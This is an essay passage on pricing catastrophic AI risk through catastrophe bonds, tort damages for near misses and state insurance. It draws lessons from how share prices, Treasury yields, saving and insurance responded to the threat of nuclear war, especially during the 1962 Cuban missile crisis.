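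Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. This is a sensible incentive, but it means the payment would partly reflect the auditors' opinion. The prices at which investors later traded the bonds would reflect investors' opinions more clearly.

The price would lean towards the views of optimists. An investor who thinks 12% is generous can buy the bond, but one who thinks it far too low can only stay away, because only the developers are buying protection. A $500 million issue needs few buyers, and all of them could think the danger is negligible. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't trust the trigger, or because an AI disaster would probably also sharply lower the value of any technology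 shares they held. Reti and Weil suggest betting against technology shares to offset those losses, which is close to the trade that Cowen urges on pessimists.

A catastrophe bond's price can be evidence about the chance of a disaster much larger than the bond could pay for. For example, a $500 million bond could be triggered by $100 billion in damage or a million deaths. Finding a sponsor is difficult, because a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, however much harm it does, and so has little reason to pay for protection against anything worse. A regulator would have to make the developer buy the cover, as Reti and Weil suggest. Investors would also have to expect to survive the disaster, with the courts and the Treasury still working. That is plausible for the examples Reti and Weil give, such as a cyberattack that badly damages the power grid. It might be plausible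 even for a million deaths, but it isn't for the collapse of civilisation or an AI takeover.

### Damages for near misses

Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which nobody could compensate the victims. A developer has no financial reason to worry about damages it will never pay. Weil also proposes that courts charge developers for this risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken.

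Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people, and a 10% chance of a near miss that injures a few. If the court values a life at $10 million, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, the damages after a near miss have to be

expected harm ÷ chance of a near miss = $10 billion ÷ 0.1 = $100 billion.

If the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the damages rise to $1 trillion. Few companies could pay that, which brings back the original problem. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise as their models become more dangerous, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But insurers may not want this business. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reports that ISO's 2026 forms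 include a new exclusion for punitive damages.

American law would have to change too. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that victims must currently prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. He would make developers liable without proof of negligence and loosen the limits on punitive damages.

A more basic difficulty with the scheme is that, when the catastrophe is extinction, the award would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can agree on. At $10 million a life, killing all eight billion people would do $80 quadrillion of harm. A court that put the chance at one in a million would count $80 billion of expected harm, and a court that put it at one in a hundred million would count $800 million. The premium for covering such awards would reflect what insurers expected judges and juries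 to believe about extinction.

Weil concedes that his scheme deters a large disaster only if smaller, more likely incidents tend to come with it. A developer whose AI would kill everyone without warning would have nothing to fear from the courts. Pessimists raise the same problem when Cowen tells them to buy puts.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely, for instance by training their models to avoid the clumsy misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and replies that damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right principle, but a court would need to know a lot about AI to apply it.

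Other critics doubt that liability can do so much. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disputes this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. A reply from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers have considerable room to reduce harm, but agrees that many things would have to go right first.

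### When the government is the insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers against uninsurable disasters and charge each one a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks through Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The fee would be a kind of price for existential risk, but it would reflect only what the experts already believed. A developer that could save millions in fees by understating its risk would also need a very large reward to be honest.

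Governments may end up bearing the largest losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slump and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They suggest covering disasters on that scale, including loss of control over AI systems, through catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the developers, like the pools that insure nuclear plants.

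A government backstop would make the smaller layers of cover easier to sell, but their prices would carry less information about the largest disasters. If the government paid every claim above $10 billion, private insurers would have no reason to care whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $20 trillion. Private premiums could then become a decent guide to the risk of AI accidents costing up to a few billion dollars. Catastrophe bonds with higher triggers might extend that to disasters costing $100 billion or more, as long as investors expected to survive the disaster and care about their losses.

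## How markets and savers treated the risk of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the nearest precedent for the dispute about AI. For decades, many people expected it to kill them, and they could still trade shares, buy bonds and decide how much to save. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most useful episode because the danger rose and fell within about a week, which left less time for other news to affect prices.

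### Prices in October 1962

On the evening of Monday 22 October, President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He ordered a naval quarantine of the island and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. American shares fell 2.63% the next day, according to *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer, 2021). The yield on four-week Treasury bills fell by about 0.005 percentage points.

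Shares rebounded late on 24 October, after traders heard that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told the philosopher Bertrand Russell in a letter that he would not act rashly. On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. According to InvestorPlace's *What Happens to Stocks When Disaster Strikes?*, the market lost less than 1% over the whole week and gained 3.5% in the two days after the threat faded.

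These movements are small compared with the one on 28 May of the same year, when American shares fell 6.95% in a day for reasons nobody has convincingly explained. In *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) also found that Canadian shares fell further on eleven other days in the early 1960s than at the height of the crisis, and that Mexican shares rose on 23 October.

Burdekin and Siklos nevertheless think that the crisis affected prices. When they look only at the worst 1% of daily returns, they find that uncertainty made the losses larger in all three countries. Their measure of uncertainty is hard to interpret, though. It is a three-day moving kurtosis, a statistic that is high when extreme values are common. The usual formula gives exactly 1.5 for any three returns that aren't all equal, so the measure can vary only if they calculated it differently.

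The S&P 500 index was flat over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), the economist Lars Christensen suggests, based on this, that the history books may be wrong about how close the world came to war.

One problem with judging the risk of nuclear war from share prices is that investors didn't know how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. American intelligence thought there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were 43,000, and it didn't know that the troops had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might well have used against an American invasion. Share prices could hardly reflect a danger that Kennedy didn't know about. The other problem is that investors who did expect a war had little reason to sell.

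### The trade that never clears

In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), the Wall Street trader Art Cashin remembers being 18 when a rumour spread that the Soviet Union had launched its missiles. He tried to sell but failed, then went to tell his mentor, a silver trader known as Professor Jack. Jack told him to buy on news like that, because if the rumour was true, everyone would be dead and "the trade will never clear".

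Today in the Markets quotes another version of the story, in which Cashin was 19 or 20 and tried to bet $100 by buying a put option, but couldn't place the trade with anyone he called. Details of such stories tend to change in retelling. If this version is right, it supports Tyler Cowen's advice to buy puts well before trouble starts. But a put would also have needed a seller who could pay after a war, and Finer points out that a nuclear exchange might have destroyed New York and Chicago, where much of American finance was based.

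Suppose a share costs $100 before the rumour and will return to $100 if the rumour is false. Jack will pay up to $100 for it whether he thinks the chance that the missiles are flying is 1% or 99%, because if they are, he will die and have no use for either the money or the share. If every trader thought as he did, the price would not fall, however believable the rumour was. An observer like Christensen would then see no change in the price and conclude that nobody was worried.

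The price does fall if investors think they might survive. Let *p* be the chance of war, *s* an investor's chance of surviving it, *m* the number of times more a dollar would be worth to her afterwards, and *L* the fraction of its value that a share would lose. If cash keeps its value, the share falls relative to cash by

*L* × *psm* / (1 − *p* + *psm*).

The table applies this to a 9% chance of a war that halves the value of shares.

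| What the investor expects from the war | Fall in the share price |
|---|---|
| She will certainly survive, and a dollar will be worth the same to her | 4.5% |
| She has an even chance of surviving, and a dollar will be worth twice as much | 4.5% |
| She has an even chance of surviving, and a dollar will be worth the same | 2.4% |
| She has a one in twenty chance of surviving, and a dollar will be worth the same | 0.2% |
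| Nobody will survive | 0% |

For a given chance of war, a deadlier war moves the price less. The actual fall of 2.63% is close to the figure in the third row, but it would also fit a much smaller chance of a milder war or a much larger chance of a deadlier one.

### Investors who expected to survive

Most Americans did not share Jack's view that a nuclear war would kill everyone. In surveys that Finer collected, the great majority put their own chances of surviving one at 50-50 or worse, but in 1963 more than half thought the country could recover. Shares might therefore still be worth something after a war, especially in companies far from the places that were bombed.

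Finer used this to look for signs of fear of nuclear war in the differences between companies. He located the headquarters of 601 listed firms, 387 of them in the ten most populous metropolitan areas. Both the public and the government's war planners expected the Soviet Union to strike the largest cities first. If investors were thinking about nuclear destruction, the share prices of the big-city firms should have fallen further than those of the others.

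Shares of big-city firms fell 0.73 percentage points more than those of other firms on 23 October, after Finer allowed for industry and the standard influences on share returns. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of firms. When he assigned firms to big cities at random a thousand times, he very rarely got a gap as large. The gap for the whole sample narrowed on 24 October, widened again, and then narrowed sharply on 9 November, the first trading day after the Defense Department released photographs of the missiles leaving Cuba.

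The method resembles Robin Hanson's comparison of refuge tickets with resort tickets, since anything that affects all firms equally cancels out. It gives a rough lower limit on investors' fear. The gap should equal the extra fraction of their value that big-city firms would lose in a war, multiplied by how much Kennedy's speech raised the chance of war as it counts in prices (the fraction multiplying *L* in the formula above). The extra loss can't exceed 100%, so that chance must have risen by at least 0.73 percentage points. If big-city firms would have lost only 20 percentage points more than the rest, the chance rose by about 3.7 percentage points.

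Share prices of firms in Florida and Texas fell further than average, as expected given how close those states are to Cuba. But those of ten firms in states with important military bases did not, even though planners expected these states to be heavily bombed. A company's headquarters is also a crude guide to where its factories and customers are, though this would normally make the gap harder to find. There is decent evidence that investors thought about where the bombs would land, but it does not show how they weighed the risk of being killed themselves.

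The expectation of death can't explain every calm market either. Burdekin and Siklos note that the main share indices of France and Poland fell by less than 25% from their peaks as the two countries faced the end of their independence early in the Second World War. Most investors there could expect to live through a defeat and would have badly wanted the money, so Jack's reasoning doesn't apply. Finer cites a study in which Białkowski and Ronn argue that investors in both countries underreacted at first. Underreaction may also explain some of the calm in 1962.

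### Was 2.63% too small?

Finer tried to work out how far shares should have fallen if investors believed what the public told pollsters. During tense periods of the Cold War, almost half of Americans told Gallup that a world war was likely within five years. From the answers of college graduates, who were more likely to own shares, he estimated that a typical investor put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 15% in calm periods and 25% in tense ones. He found that a risk equivalent to 30% a year during crises would produce those figures. An average crisis lasted 0.30 years, so the implied chance that it would end in nuclear war was about 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%.

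This estimate depends on several strong assumptions. For instance, Finer has to assume that someone who calls a war "likely" gives it a probability of at least 50%. About a third of graduates put the danger close to zero, and if they set share prices, 9% is far too high.

Taking the 9% as given, Finer finds that shares fell less than his model predicts if investors were as averse to risk as economists usually assume. Matching the actual fall requires a risk aversion of 2.00 if a war would halve survivors' consumption, or 1.41 if it would cut consumption by 90%. Studies of ordinary disasters typically use 3 or more. Investors may have underreacted, they may have minded risk less than economists assume, or the surveys may be a poor guide to what investors believed.

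Finer adds a reason to doubt the surveys: many of the people trading in 1962 were managing other people's money, so they had the professional reason Peter Thiel describes for ignoring a possible collapse.

Much of the fall could also have come before the crisis. In Finer's model, shares lose about 4.6% when relations between the superpowers turn from good to tense, which is over 70% more than they lose when tension becomes a crisis. American shares had been falling for much of 1962 while newspapers reported on Soviet arms in Cuba. Burdekin and Siklos can't tell whether Cuba was the cause, though they see no obvious alternative.

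### Why Treasury yields barely moved

The bond market's reaction is more puzzling than the share market's. Under the formula that links hazard and interest, if nuclear war had meant extinction, a danger of 30% a year would have added about 30 percentage points to short-term interest rates while the crisis lasted, but the yield on Treasury bills hardly changed.

The work of the Harvard economist Robert Barro suggests why the risk of nuclear war might have had little effect on interest rates. In 2006 he argued that the small chance of a disaster such as a depression or a world war can explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. Fear of such a disaster lowers interest rates, while fear of extinction raises them. A nuclear war could have impoverished investors or killed them, so the two effects may have offset each other.

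Using the same symbols as before, and with *R* for the fraction of its debts that the government would repay after a war, the fear of war multiplies the value of a bond payment by

1 − *p* + *psmR*.

Suppose an investor has an even chance of surviving a nuclear war, a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if she survived, and the government would repay in full. Then *s* × *m* × *R* equals 1, and the fear of war has no effect on the interest rate, whatever *p* is. If the government would repay only half instead, the fear raises the rate. If a dollar would be worth four times as much to a survivor instead of twice as much, the fear lowers the rate. A flat yield is therefore consistent with investors who had no fear of war and with investors who were terrified of a war in which *s* × *m* × *R* would be about 1. Finer's model matches the bill yield, but he was free to choose the fraction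 of the debt that investors expected to get back.

Barro estimated the size and frequency of disasters from the economic collapses of the twentieth century, which include two world wars but no nuclear war between great powers. Finer's results suggest that investors in 1962 took account of a disaster that had never happened. If so, economists who use models based only on past disasters may misinterpret prices, because some of what looks like extreme caution about ordinary slumps could be reasonable fear of something worse.

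### Saving under the threat of war

Fear of war should also be visible in how much people save, even if no trader can profit from it.

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested whether the threat of nuclear war reduced saving in the United States after 1945. He added measures of how threatened people felt to a standard statistical model of saving. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight the nearer they think the world is to nuclear disaster. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every version of the test, private saving was lower when the threat was higher, and the effect was large and statistically significant. Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive, but thought economists might have overlooked an important influence on saving and perhaps on asset prices and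 interest rates.

The clock is a poor measure of public fear. It stood at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, when the editors moved it back to twelve minutes, so it did not move during the Cuban missile crisis. The editors changed it only eleven times between 1947 and 1984. With so few changes, almost anything else that changed gradually over the same decades, such as inflation or the growth of pensions, could produce a similar pattern. The press index changes more often, but newspapers may write about nuclear war because of a film or an election.

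A large effect is still plausible in theory. Suppose people believe Finer's figures, and the chance of a nuclear war within five years rises from 15% to 25%. If a war would kill half the population, each person's yearly chance of dying in one rises from about 1.6% to 2.8%. The simplest version of the model behind the end times portfolio implies that people should then spend an extra 1.2% of their wealth each year. For a household with savings worth four times its yearly income, that is about 5% of income, at least as much as many families save.

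Surveys of individuals avoid the problem of having too few changes to study. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. The Cold War was ending, and fear had already fallen. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, compared with 29% in 1989. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to have cut their saving. They also planned to save less relative to their current saving. These relationships held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

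People who are gloomy about nuclear war may also be gloomy about their jobs or health, and researchers cannot control for every such difference. Following the same people to see whether they saved more as they became less afraid would be more convincing. The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and saved less than people in most rich countries, but those countries also differ in taxes, pensions and much else.

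Fear of being left alive but poor would have made people save more, so those who saved less were probably thinking mainly about dying or about losing their savings. Births give a similar hint. Burdekin and Siklos cite a study by Raschky and Wang, who found that fertility rose in states closer to Cuba nine months after the crisis. Raschky and Wang took this as a sign that people who think they may soon die care less about the future, although the increase in Florida was only about 0.2 children per thousand women.

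Together, the studies modestly support the claim that a shared fear of death reduces saving, on which the interest-rate argument about AI depends. They do not show that this fear raised interest rates.

### How the market found the lithium

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to identify the classified material that fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He was working at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military. He looked up companies that produced the likely materials and saw that the shares of one, a lithium producer, had soared. He named lithium in a short paper, which RAND quickly withdrew and destroyed.

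Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in 2014, after the government had declassified enough information to check the result. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose 28% in March 1954, the month of a large American hydrogen bomb test, and 461% over the year. Finer cites this as evidence that investors can infer classified information.

Anyone who knew or guessed that the bomb contained lithium could buy the shares, wait for the government's orders to show up in the company's accounts, and spend the profit. The buyer could profit without a war, and a war would probably have made the shares worthless, along with everything else she owned. The market was good at revealing how to build the bomb because investors could profit from that knowledge if the world survived, but they had no comparable reason to find out whether anyone would use it.

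For the same reason, the success of people who bought Nvidia shares early is weak evidence about whether markets would notice that AI was going to kill everyone.

### Insurance for reactors but not for war

Insurers never priced nuclear war, because ordinary policies exclude it. They also excluded accidents at nuclear power stations, which were new in the 1950s and could cause more damage than any single insurer could pay for. American insurers therefore formed pools, in which many companies each took a small share of the same risk.

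In 1957 private insurance pools could offer $60 million of cover against claims from the public. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. The cap was 8% of that estimate, and private insurers had to price cover for less than 1% of it.

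Under the current law, a pool insures the first $500 million at each large site. If an accident costs more, every company that runs a large reactor has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and liability stops there. The Act still excludes damage from an act of war.

Cristian Trout takes this system as a model for AI. He wants the government to insure AI developers against disasters that private insurers won't cover. He also argues that developers should be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, without proof of negligence, and that the law should make them insure that liability. Insurers with their own money at stake would then inspect the developers and press them to be careful, as the nuclear pools do with power stations. The limit makes the risk insurable, and the inspections could be valuable even if the premiums are only roughly right.

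The model has the same weakness as other capped or state-backed cover when used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The nuclear premium covers only the first $500 million. The companies pay for the next layer only after an accident, so that layer has no premium to observe, and nobody pays for the damage above the cap.

### From missiles to AI

Jack's reasoning applies to AI at least as well as it did to missiles. A nuclear war would probably have left survivors, some of whom might have collected on a bet, whereas many pessimists about AI expect none. A rumour that an AI system was about to kill everyone should therefore move share prices less than the Cuban crisis did, if investors understood and believed it. In practice, investors would probably also fear a milder disaster and sell because of that.

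Investors in 1962 also had a much clearer idea of the nuclear threat than investors now have of the threat from AI. They had seen what single bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and could make a sensible guess about which American cities would be attacked first. An investor who takes the danger from AI seriously has no such precedent, and still has to decide what form the danger would take and which companies would suffer before everyone else did.

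The Soviet missiles in Cuba were plainly bad news for American shares as a whole, although a few firms stood to gain from military orders. On 23 October, industries connected with war production did best and those that relied on consumers' luxuries did worst. An AI announcement, by contrast, usually raises both fear and the hope of profit. If Kennedy had also made a credible promise in his speech to double the growth of corporate earnings, shares might have soared on 23 October even if investors had been just as frightened.

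Finer's comparison between companies could avoid that problem for some AI disasters. Burdekin and Siklos cite research showing that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the shares of electricity companies with nuclear plants did much worse than those of companies without them. After a serious AI-enabled attack on a power grid, a researcher could compare the shares of companies that need uninterrupted electricity with those of companies that can manage without it. But the method needs some firms to be safer than others, so it would not work for human extinction, which no firm would escape wherever it was based.
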